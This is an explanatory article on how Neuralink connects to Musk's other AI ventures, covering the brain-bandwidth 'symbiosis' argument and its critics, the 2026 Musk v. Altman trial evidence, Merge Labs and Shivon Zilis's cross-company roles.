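# Neuralink's ties to Elon Musk's other AI ventures: OpenAI, Tesla and xAI

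## Neuralink's place in Musk's account of AI risk

Neuralink is an American company that develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read brain activity and turn it into computer commands. Elon Musk co-founded it in 2016, a year after he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, which develops self-driving software and a humanoid robot called Optimus, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At various times he has presented each of the four companies as relevant to the same danger, that AI will outgrow human control or that very few people will control it. It became easier to judge how closely the companies are connected through people, money and products in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to trial and his rocket company SpaceX published a prospectus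 for the sale of its shares.

The table's dates for Musk's exit from OpenAI, the creation of OpenAI's capped-profit arm (a company that limits what investors can earn) and the start of xAI come from a timeline that OpenAI published as a party to the dispute. Musk uses "counterweight" to mean an organisation strong enough to stop Google and its laboratory DeepMind from dominating AI.

| Company | Founded | Legal form | Musk's role | Its part in making AI safe, according to Musk |
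|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit; added a capped-profit arm in March 2019 | Co-founder; resigned as co-chair in February 2018 | Keeps the power of AI out of a few hands |
| Neuralink | 2016 | Private company | Co-founder | Links brains to computers fast enough for people to keep up with AI |
| Tesla | 2003 | Public company | Chief executive | In 2018, the company he wanted OpenAI to join, as a counterweight to Google |
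| xAI | 2023 | For-profit company; SpaceX acquired it in 2026 | Founder | Builds an AI that seeks the truth and therefore values humanity |

### The implant and its trials

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016, was the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation of 28 January 2024 in *The Merge*. A surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot then sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Electrodes on the threads lie against the neurons and pick up their electrical signals. A device the size of a quarter collects the signals and sends them wirelessly to a computer. Software matches patterns in the signals to the movements the person intends. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking of where it should go, and a user can write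 by selecting letters the same way. Before the operation, Arbaugh tapped at a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which describes Neuralink's ambition better than its device. The implant gives its user something like a mouse, and any chatbot he uses with it, including Grok, runs on a separate computer.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the launch of LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company relies on when it asks to sell a device. Neuralink said it had more than 30 participants to date and invited people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, to take part. It did not say how many people LINK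 will enrol, how long it will run or when it might finish. As Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the FDA approved a study. The implant remains investigational, and even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

### The symbiosis argument

Neuralink's device lets paralysed people control a cursor. Musk connects this work to the dangers of AI with an argument about what he calls symbiosis, the joining of human minds to AI through a fast brain link.

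1. AI will surpass people, and by a wide margin.
2. Even an AI that meant no harm would leave people behind.
3. What holds people back in dealing with machines is bandwidth, the rate at which they can get information out of their heads.
4. A fast link between brain and computer removes that limit.
5. So people with such a link could keep up with AI, and building one is a response to the risk.

The second step matters most for Neuralink, because it gives the company a purpose even if every other effort at AI safety succeeds.

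Musk had most of this account in place by 1 June 2016, when he spoke at the Code Conference in California. He said that a digital superintelligence might exceed people "by a lot" and that it was very important for it to be benign, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *The power of AI should “not be concentrated in the hands of a few”* (2016). The South China Morning Post reported that he expected AI to treat people like pets even in the mildest case. Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'* quotes him as saying, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." One remedy he proposed was a "neural lace", a wireless interface between the brain and a person's "digital self", which would help ordinary people keep pace with AI. The other was OpenAI, which he described as a way to keep AI from concentrating in few hands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech,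 cars, and life during Code Conference*. Three days later, he posted that a neural lace was what mattered for "symbiosis with machines". ScienceAlert reproduced the post, which names no company.

In April 2017, Musk explained Neuralink at length to the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote about it in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk forecast a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, as reported in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017), and said healthy people might have implants within eight to ten years. Urban's essay opens with his own comparison of Neuralink to Tesla and SpaceX, in which those two companies change what people will do and Neuralink changes what people will be.

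By 2018 Musk was calling symbiosis with AI the purpose of Neuralink "from a long-term existential standpoint". In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared humanity's prospects with those of the great apes, which humans, being more intelligent, had pushed into small parts of the world. He said that Neuralink would bring "a sort of democratization of intelligence", so that nobody had a monopoly on it. Two years earlier he had used nearly the same words about OpenAI, whose board he had since left. In these remarks he spoke of AI in general and named no developers. At Neuralink's public launch in July 2019 he again said that a benign AI would leave people behind, and presented the implant as a way for them to go along with it.

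Musk's 2026 statements about Neuralink differ in emphasis. In June, remarks attributed to him spread on social media promising speech for people who cannot talk, sight for people without eyes or optic nerves, and "superhuman cybernetic abilities", according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). On 23 September he repeated the bandwidth argument on Chinese state television. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news item, summarises his remarks. He said that people peak at about 100 bits per second while computers exchange trillions, so an AI dealing with a person would be like a person talking to a tree, even if the AI were friendly and wanted to serve people. He added that any technology that speeds up human communication improves the alignment of people and machines. In this summary, Neuralink is the only one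 of his AI-related ventures that he discusses. OpenAI and xAI are not mentioned, and Tesla appears only in his job title.

### How much there is to send

The third premise can be put to a numerical test. One bit is the information that settles a single evenly balanced yes-or-no question. English text carries little of it per letter, because the letters so far make the next one easy to guess: about one bit per character, on an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. For someone who types 40 words a minute, at five characters a word, the sum is

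40 words/min × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ÷ 60 s/min ≈ 3.3 bits per second.

Treating all 26 letters as equally likely would give nearly five bits per letter and a total close to 16. That would overstate the information, because the reader could have guessed much of the text.

The brain may not be much faster than the fingers' three bits per second, which is a problem for Musk's argument that the fingers are the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and found that they cluster around 10 bits per second, whether or not the task involves the hands. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, competitors memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record-holder memorized the arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds,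 a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with little movement involved. Solving the cube then takes about as long. If slow hands were the obstacle, memorizing should take far less time than solving.

The table compares some of their figures with an ordinary typist's. The speech implant's rate comes from the same calculation, applied to its 62 words a minute.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
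| Typing, 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech, 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| Typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Spoken presentation, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards, record pace | 18 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"Ten" is thus an order of magnitude, and some tasks run several times faster. None comes near a thousand.

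Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that the mind holds many possible actions and thoughts at once while the mouth lets out only one. The feeling arises because a person could take any of about a thousand next actions or thoughts at any moment. In fact, they happen one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain, wired to a computer, would communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

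Several people have answered them. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, published by Paradromics, a rival implant maker with an obvious interest in the question, calculates a rate of 465 bits per second from 14 groups of joints, each with ten positions, sampled ten times a second. But this calculation treats every joint as independent and every posture as equally likely, and much of the total is motion that nobody chose. Movement signals are a good reason to build a rich interface for a prosthetic limb, but they do little to support the case for symbiosis, because Musk wants to send thoughts to an AI. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument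 "pretty airtight".

Jiang (2026) gives a better reply in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. Existing measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, Jiang notes, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that people never express through speech or movement. Whether such a stream exists is an open empirical question. Jiang also separates three quantities that are all called "bandwidth": how many neural signals a device can record, how many distinct brain states software can identify from them, and how much a person can choose, confirm and endorse as their own expression. More electrodes directly increase the first. They also help with the second, because reliably detecting even a slow signal takes a lot of raw data. The third depends on how quickly a person decides. A word may be active in the language system but still be only one of several candidates,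 and a system that sent it unconfirmed would be sending something the person had not said. Jiang therefore expects real gains early on and steeply diminishing ones later.

That is enough to justify building better implants, but not enough to support the symbiosis argument. Anyone who can talk can already go from three bits per second to about ten. *Leverage Laws (2026)*, a paper on how people direct AI agents, puts the natural limit for spoken instructions near 20 bits per second and notes that voice-to-text tools are already approaching it. Musk needs a gain of many orders of magnitude, and the evidence is weakest for a gain that large. He seems to accept that today's hardware is far from achieving it. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), another Chinese report on the September interview, he conceded that there is a huge gap between current devices and the interface he has in mind.

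One way around this problem is to measure what the person and machine can do together, rather than what the person sends. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids (2025)* does this by treating an augmented brain's capacity as the brain's own fixed capacity plus whatever the machine adds. It concludes that, with sufficiently advanced technology, the total has no upper limit. This is true almost by definition, but it is equally true of a person with a laptop, and only the machine's contribution grows.

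### Speed and goals

Even if the link worked as Musk hopes, it would not make an AI's goals safe. An AI whose goals did not include doing what people want would only receive their wishes sooner. At the Code Conference, Musk treated the two matters separately, asking first that a superintelligence be benign and then how people might avoid becoming its pets. His September 2026 claim that faster communication improves alignment connects the two without an argument.

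The claim has some merit. Getting a machine to do what people want is difficult partly because they have to tell it what they want in enough detail, and soon enough to correct it. A person who could convey more would leave less to be inferred. This helps only with a system that already tends to follow instructions. The benefit also looks small by Musk's own figures. If computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at a hundred, computers are ten billion times faster. An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave computers ahead by a factor of ten million.

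Musk's defenders could answer that symbiosis means more than quick messages, since an AI that becomes part of a person is no longer a separate party whose goals need checking. But that would apply only to the merged AI. Any system that someone else built and ran separately would be as dangerous as before, so symbiosis cannot replace the work on AI itself that Musk assigned to OpenAI and later to xAI.

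### What the trials are for

These objections don't apply to the medical case, which needs only a few bits per second. Zheng and Meister do question implants for most paralysed people, because those people can hear and speak and could dictate to a computer without surgery. They make an exception for conditions that can take away speech, such as ALS, the disease for which LINK is recruiting. Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, was typing with brain signals by 2025. Even the slowest implant in the table above is a large gain for someone in his position.

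Neuralink's medical aim and its aim of giving implants to healthy people have moved far apart since the forecasts of 2017. The medical product, expected around 2021, reached its first patient in 2024 and is still in trials. Implants for healthy people were expected between 2025 and 2027. A critic in MIT Technology Review wrote at the time that this would not happen, and as of late 2026 the trial the company has announced is for people with ALS. Success in that trial would show that the device is safe and useful enough for patients who have lost the use of their hands and may lose their voice, but healthy people can already talk to an AI at 13 bits per second without surgery.

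## OpenAI and Neuralink: shared premises, recruitment and the break

Musk backed OpenAI because he did not trust Google with AI. Google had owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, since 2014. Musk was a close friend of Google co-founder Larry Page and used to stay at his house. By Musk's account, they talked late into the night about AI safety, and Page did not take it seriously enough. The New York Times has described one of these arguments, at a party where guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then accused him of favouring humans over the digital life of the future, an insult Musk later called "the last straw".

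Page's picture of the future already included the merger of people and machines that Musk later founded Neuralink to bring about. Both men expected AI to surpass unaided humans, but they disagreed about whether it would matter if people lost to it.

Musk testified in April 2026 that he had decided "we've got to have some counterpoint to Google" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). His 2015 emails, included in The Verge's running list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), support this. He wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind" because anyone would be able to use its AI, whereas he accused DeepMind of a "one-ring-to-rule-them-all" attitude. He also meant to draw on his other companies from the start, offering OpenAI sensor data from Tesla's cars and suggesting that its staff could take part of their pay in SpaceX stock. But when he asked the chip maker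 Nvidia in April 2016 to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer, he stressed that OpenAI was "unaffiliated with Tesla".

By December 2016, Musk was having doubts about OpenAI, and he shared them with his associates at Neuralink. He told them that DeepMind was moving very fast, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". In the passage The Verge quotes, Musk does not give Neuralink a role in fixing these problems.

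### Money and a shared building

OpenAI said at its launch in December 2015 that its funders, Musk among them, had together committed $1 billion. Musk had proposed that figure in an email the month before, offering to cover whatever other donors did not provide. William Savitt, who represented OpenAI at the trial, asked him how much he had given. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk replied, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. In a 2023 post he had put his donations at $100 million. OpenAI put them at less than $45 million, and those of other donors at more than $90 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

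Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, most of it by the end of 2017. Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, counted $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. In August 2017 Birchall held back the usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. After that Musk mainly paid the rent. The remaining $6.6 million or so is close to three years' rent at the 2017 rate of $175,000 a month. In November 2017, according to notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Musk said he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash and that other people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

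The rent was for the Pioneer Building, a three-storey landmark in San Francisco's Mission District. In June 2016 Birchall told Musk that the lease was ready for Altman to sign. Musk objected and wanted Altman's name off the lease. Because he was "personally on the hook" for the rent, he regarded it as a Musk Foundation building that would house OpenAI, Neuralink and perhaps some people from SpaceX or Tesla. A month later OpenAI asked whether start-ups from Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman then ran, could use the spare rooms. Musk refused because he wanted part of the building for Neuralink.

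OpenAI and Neuralink came to share an address because Musk was paying for the building and had room to fill. Neuralink had its headquarters there for a time. Musk's first complaint against OpenAI identified his company Musk Industries as the leaseholder, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI exits San Francisco HQ after Elon Musk stops paying rent* (2024). OpenAI had a looser arrangement, a tenancy at will signed by Altman, which either side can normally end at any time.

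OpenAI moved out in July 2024, after eight years. An unnamed person familiar with the move told the San Francisco Business Times that it left partly because Musk was running a competitor, xAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was growing and needed more space. Both explanations may be true. The one in The Real Deal's headline is less convincing. Musk stopped paying the rent in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, but OpenAI stayed for another four years. Musk Industries offered the building for sublease, and xAI later moved in.

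### Hiring from OpenAI

Musk sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018 and so owed it a duty of loyalty. In 2017 he hired one of its leading researchers for Tesla and gave Neuralink permission to recruit others.

The researcher was Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that early in 2017 Musk asked the company to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. It says Karpathy, Brockman and two colleagues spent a good deal of time on it, and that this work led to Tesla hiring Karpathy. That is OpenAI's side of the story, but Musk himself announced the hire in a June 2017 email quoted by The Verge. He predicted that the "OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me" but thought the hire was necessary.

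In an October 2017 email, Musk told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI" and said he had "no problem" with Rapoport pitching its staff. Negotiations over OpenAI's future had broken down in September, and early in October, according to OpenAI, Musk was asking Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to prove their commitment to the nonprofit. One of his conditions was that they sign a non-solicit agreement, which is ordinarily a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff for another employer, even though he was letting Neuralink recruit from OpenAI that same month.

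Savitt asked Musk about the email in court. "I believe it's a free world," Musk said, and people should be able to work where they like. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lawler, 2026) records his answers to his own lawyer. Musk said he had hired Karpathy only after Karpathy said he was leaving OpenAI, and that as far as he knew, Neuralink had poached nobody. Asked whether he had seriously tried to recruit anyone else for Tesla, he said, "I don't think so."

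Musk's answer about Tesla is hard to reconcile with a text message he sent around the time he left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He told Shivon Zilis, an aide who acted as a go-between with OpenAI, that "we are going to actively try to move three or four people" to Tesla. No such message contradicts his answer about Neuralink. The October email shows that Musk was willing to let Neuralink take staff from OpenAI and saw no conflict in it. It does not show that anyone moved, and OpenAI's lawyer named no one in the exchanges that Bloomberg and Lawler describe.

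### Who would control OpenAI

The negotiations that failed in September 2017 were about turning OpenAI into a business. Its researchers had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In July Sutskever asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would take less than $10 billion of hardware. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" that night and wrote that it was time for the next step.

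Everyone involved accepted that the next step was a company that could take investment, but they disagreed about who would run it. Zilis reported that Musk would hardly move from his demand to own between 50 and 60 per cent. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a table of shares that met this demand, and Musk described the board he wanted in an email of 13 September.

| | Proposed share | Board seats under Musk's plan |
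|---|---|---|
| Musk | 51.20% | 4 |
| Altman | 11.01% | 1 |
| Brockman | 11.01% | 1 |
| Sutskever | 11.01% | 1 |
| Employees (the remainder) | about 15.8% | 0 |

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as new investors brought in directors. He was aiming for 12 directors, or more likely 16 if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world. With four of 16 seats, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he was comfortable with. He told the jury that he had also meant his majority shareholding to shrink fast.

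Musk's own rules would have let him prevent this. He wanted each new director to be approved by all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have stopped the board from growing. His four directors could have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as they liked. Musk thought this hardly mattered because, in his experience, decisions among sensible directors almost never came down to a deciding vote.

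On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a route to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him that he feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which he could become dictator himself. They also had doubts about Altman and told him they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. According to OpenAI, Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and spoke of his children controlling AGI during a discussion of succession.

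Musk replied the same day, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them they could start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. In court he said that his co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted a company in which they owned as much as possible. Altman, however, testified that Musk's proposed split undervalued the work of Brockman and Sutskever.

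This argument is more relevant to Musk's account of AI risk than the hiring is. He had founded OpenAI so that no one person or company would control the most powerful AI, and he later said Neuralink would spread intelligence in the same way. But his OpenAI partners concluded that his terms would have allowed one person to control the most powerful AI.

### Tesla as the counterweight

Within weeks Musk proposed putting OpenAI inside Tesla instead. OpenAI has written that he promised an immediate budget of $1 billion that would rise steeply. He also offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board. The team did not want to join Tesla. In his notes from 6 November 2017, Brockman ranked a for-profit company with proper controls first, the nonprofit second, and Tesla below both. He and Sutskever had given one reason in their September letter, when the plan was only to buy a chip company through Tesla. They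 wrote that Tesla had a duty to earn as much as it could for its shareholders, which differed from OpenAI's mission.

Karpathy, by then at Tesla, made the case for the merger in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete with Google. If it kept publishing its research, it might even help Google, which could copy the advances for free. He argued that Tesla already had the cars, the onboard computers and the internet connections. With OpenAI's help, it might have full self-driving in two or three years and sell enough vehicles to pay for AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was right. He added that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

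Musk's lawyers disputed some of this history at the trial. Lopatto (2026) reported that one of them accused Altman of lying when he testified that Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, because Altman had said in his deposition that he was not sure either way. The discrepancy may count against Altman's memory or candour, but the January emails document the plan independently of his testimony.

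Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. As he left, he told Brockman that he would build a competitor to OpenAI inside Tesla and that OpenAI had zero chance, according to Brockman's testimony as reported by Lopatto (2026). Brockman recalled that the most important thing was for Google to have a counterweight.

### The email to Gabe Newell

An email exchange between Musk and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video-game company Valve, links OpenAI, Tesla and Neuralink. PC Gamer's *Thanks to Musk v. Altman lawsuit, it's now public record* dates Newell's email to late October 2018, and The Verge dates Musk's side of the exchange to November. Musk had been off OpenAI's board for at least eight months by then.

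Newell wanted a tour of SpaceX for the game designer Hideo Kojima. He mentioned OpenAI and said he was unsure how involved Musk still was. He also asked about Neuralink, because he had come to believe that there was a consumer market for devices that stimulate the brain. Musk took up all of it. On Neuralink he suggested people to talk to and passed on some news he called "highly confidential": the company could now implant about 6,000 electrodes in a monkey's brain with a decent signal, using electronics that sat flush with the skull and left only a USB-C socket showing. "Very trippy," he wrote. "Just like Neuromancer." (In William Gibson's novel of that name, hackers connect their brains directly to a computer network.)

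Musk then told Newell that he still gave OpenAI some money and heard from Altman every few weeks, but had lost confidence that it could be an effective counterweight to Google and DeepMind and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". Tesla had billions of dollars a year to spend on hardware, which he thought gave it "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". He added that this was "probably worth talking about at some point". PC Gamer reported that Newell had given OpenAI $20 million and advised it informally, which made him a useful person to tell.

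The email does not connect Neuralink with the danger from AI, and it discusses both because Newell had raised them. Musk describes the implant as an engineering feat with a science-fiction flavour. On the problem of Google, he names OpenAI as the tool that failed and Tesla as its replacement. This was a natural place to mention Neuralink if he saw it as part of the same plan, since Newell cared about both AI and brain devices. But the omission is weak evidence that he saw them as separate, because he was answering a friend's questions, and in 2018 he was also telling Axios that symbiosis with AI was Neuralink's long-term purpose. The email does show that he saw being a "counterweight" as a job for AI laboratories with large budgets. Savitt used it in court to show that Musk had once hoped to make Tesla an AI power (Robertson, 2026).

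### The lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June, sued again in federal court in August and later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, as a defendant, according to defence lawyers in The American Lawyer (2026). He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Bloomberg put the damages he sought at up to $134 billion and Fortune (2026) at $150 billion.

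Savitt asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was itself a safety risk. Musk said that it created "some safety risk", and agreed that this applied to xAI. He said he objected to turning a charity into a business. He also conceded that all the companies of his that Savitt listed were for-profit, and Savitt pointed out that Musk had not started a nonprofit since OpenAI.

The case depended on when Musk should have known he had grounds to sue, because the law limits how long a plaintiff can wait. Altman sent him the terms of the proposed for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. According to OpenAI, Musk's only comment on the draft was that it should make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that he had not read the fine print of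 the 2018 terms, that Altman reassured him in 2020 that OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and that he had no basis to sue before he did.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was a defeat for him (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. The jury also did not rule on Musk's conduct as a director, because nobody had sued him over the emails about Karpathy and Neuralink that the defence used against him.

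### Merge Labs

In January 2026, before the trial, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman had co-founded and that raised about $250 million in its first funding round. Merge Labs hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of threading electrodes into the brain as Neuralink does. OpenAI said it would also help the company with AI models for its research.

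Altman had held a version of the symbiosis argument since at least December 2017, when he published the essay "The Merge". He wrote that a merger of people and machines was "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for people and AI to be on one team. He and Musk agreed on this even as they were falling out over who should control OpenAI, which was then still looking for a way forward that did not involve Tesla. But Altman had a looser idea of merging. He thought it had already begun, with phones and social media, and that it might end with electrodes in the brain or just with people becoming close friends with a chatbot.

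## Shivon Zilis and others who worked across the companies

Apart from Musk, Shivon Zilis is the clearest case of someone who worked across his AI ventures. In 2017 she carried messages between Musk and OpenAI's other founders, and she later joined OpenAI's board. She also worked for Tesla and Neuralink.

Zilis came from venture capital, where she specialised in AI. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered to make her its chief operating officer. According to Local News Matters, which covered her testimony in May 2026, she thought a laboratory with no products did not need one and offered instead to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk through OpenAI in 2016 and was working for him by 2017.

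| Period | Post at OpenAI | Posts at Musk's companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Unpaid adviser | None |
| 2017–2019 | Adviser and go-between | Tesla and Neuralink |
| 2020–2023 | Director of the nonprofit | Neuralink |
| Since 2023 | None | Neuralink |

Zilis is director of operations and special projects at Neuralink. By March 2025 she had been there for nearly eight years (Beltran, *The top power players at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain tech startup*, 2025). She told the court that her job under Musk was to find and remove bottlenecks, and that it took 80 to 100 hours a week. Musk called her his "chief of staff", a title she rejected.

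Accounts of Zilis's employers differ. Lopatto (2026), in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, quotes her as saying that from 2017 she worked on Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI". Local News Matters lists SpaceX, Neuralink and Tesla. Gold, in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, lists Tesla, xAI and Neuralink. Tesla and Neuralink appear in all three accounts, and her emails from 2018 mention both. Her phrase shows that someone close to Musk counted Neuralink among his AI ventures. She also included OpenAI, a nonprofit he did not own, in the same portfolio as his companies.

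### Go-between

During the 2017 negotiations, OpenAI's founders used Zilis to reach Musk. She told Altman when Musk was "in a good headspace" for a difficult conversation, and she took notes on what each of them wanted. "They were kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes," she testified, as quoted by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*.

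Zilis was not neutral. On 20 August 2017 she wrote that OpenAI would probably discover that week that its quarterly $5 million was on hold, "albeit correctly", and that this might have a big psychological effect. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the hold on 1 September. She also wrote to Birchall that the founders would not go ahead without a guarantee that Musk's control would end. "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want," she added, but they were holding firm.

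Musk was entitled to know what the others were asking for, because he was OpenAI's co-chair at the time and a party to the negotiations, so not all of this should be treated as leaking. OpenAI itself describes Zilis as his liaison in this period. The evidence that she kept information from OpenAI, including the hold on its money, is more awkward.

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and asked for guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk chose "close and friendly" and, in the same message, said he planned to move staff to Tesla. He expected others to follow without active recruitment. Zilis suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever. MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases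 chats with Musk* (2025) reported that a federal judge had unsealed an exchange between the two about his departure.

Zilis gave the jury a milder reading of the text. She said Musk and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup". He was still donating and they were still meeting, so she said she wanted to know whether he wished to continue "in his heart of hearts". Her explanation fits the circumstances, since Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent, but it fits the text less well, because in it she asked about information and her duty to Musk. Cross-examination also revealed that she had not remembered this context at her deposition, the sworn questioning before trial.

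PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* describes an email of 23 April 2018 in which Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's effort to beat a team of five at Dota 2 was "looking better than anticipated". She said the progress was making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. She also told him how she was dividing her time between OpenAI and her work for Neuralink and Tesla. She added that Altman and Brockman had asked her to join an informal advisory board, whose only member so far was Newell. She thought this "better than the formal board given potential conflicts", and asked Musk to tell her if he would prefer something else.

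Musk had left the board and was planning a rival laboratory at Tesla when he received this information about OpenAI's progress and its staff's private expectations. Altman may have told him some of it anyway, but the email leaves little doubt that Zilis was reporting to Musk on OpenAI and let him decide what position she should take there.

Tesla never created an AGI laboratory. "It just never got legs," Zilis testified. She said Tesla had concentrated on practical uses of AI, such as Autopilot and the chips to run it, while OpenAI did fundamental research. She also defended Musk's idea that AGI work might be "buried" inside Tesla, away from public view, saying all four founders had believed that early secrecy could help avoid an arms race.

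### On OpenAI's board

In 2020 Zilis joined OpenAI's board, although the idea of a formal seat had worried her two years earlier. Altman invited her, and she said she accepted because few people were interested in pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity.

Directors of a nonprofit generally have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and those of anyone else they work for. A director may have a second employer with competing interests, but she should tell the other directors about the conflict, stay out of decisions it could affect and keep the organisation's information confidential. When OpenAI's board considered an energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, the two disclosed that interest and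 did not vote. Zilis still disliked the deal, which she called a "major bet on a speculative technology".

OpenAI's leaders knew that Zilis worked for Musk, but not that he was the father of the twins she had in 2021. She put her agreement with Musk to keep this confidential ahead of her obligation to tell OpenAI, and disclosed it only in July 2022, when Business Insider was about to report it. The children gave her a lasting personal tie to a man who had threatened to compete with OpenAI, and for about a year the other directors could not take that tie into account when considering her conflict of interest.

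Zilis testified that she phoned Altman as soon as she had told her father. Brockman said he learned of it from the press, and that Zilis then told him the children were conceived by IVF and the relationship was "entirely platonic". In court she described a romantic "one-off" with Musk around the time they met. Brockman said other directors wanted her removed, but he and Altman voted to keep her. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said.

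Brockman had been friends with Zilis since 2013, which may have made it easier to trust her. Her closeness to Musk created the conflict, but it also gave OpenAI a practical reason to keep her on the board. OpenAI has written that she "helped us navigate Elon's moods" when he lashed out.

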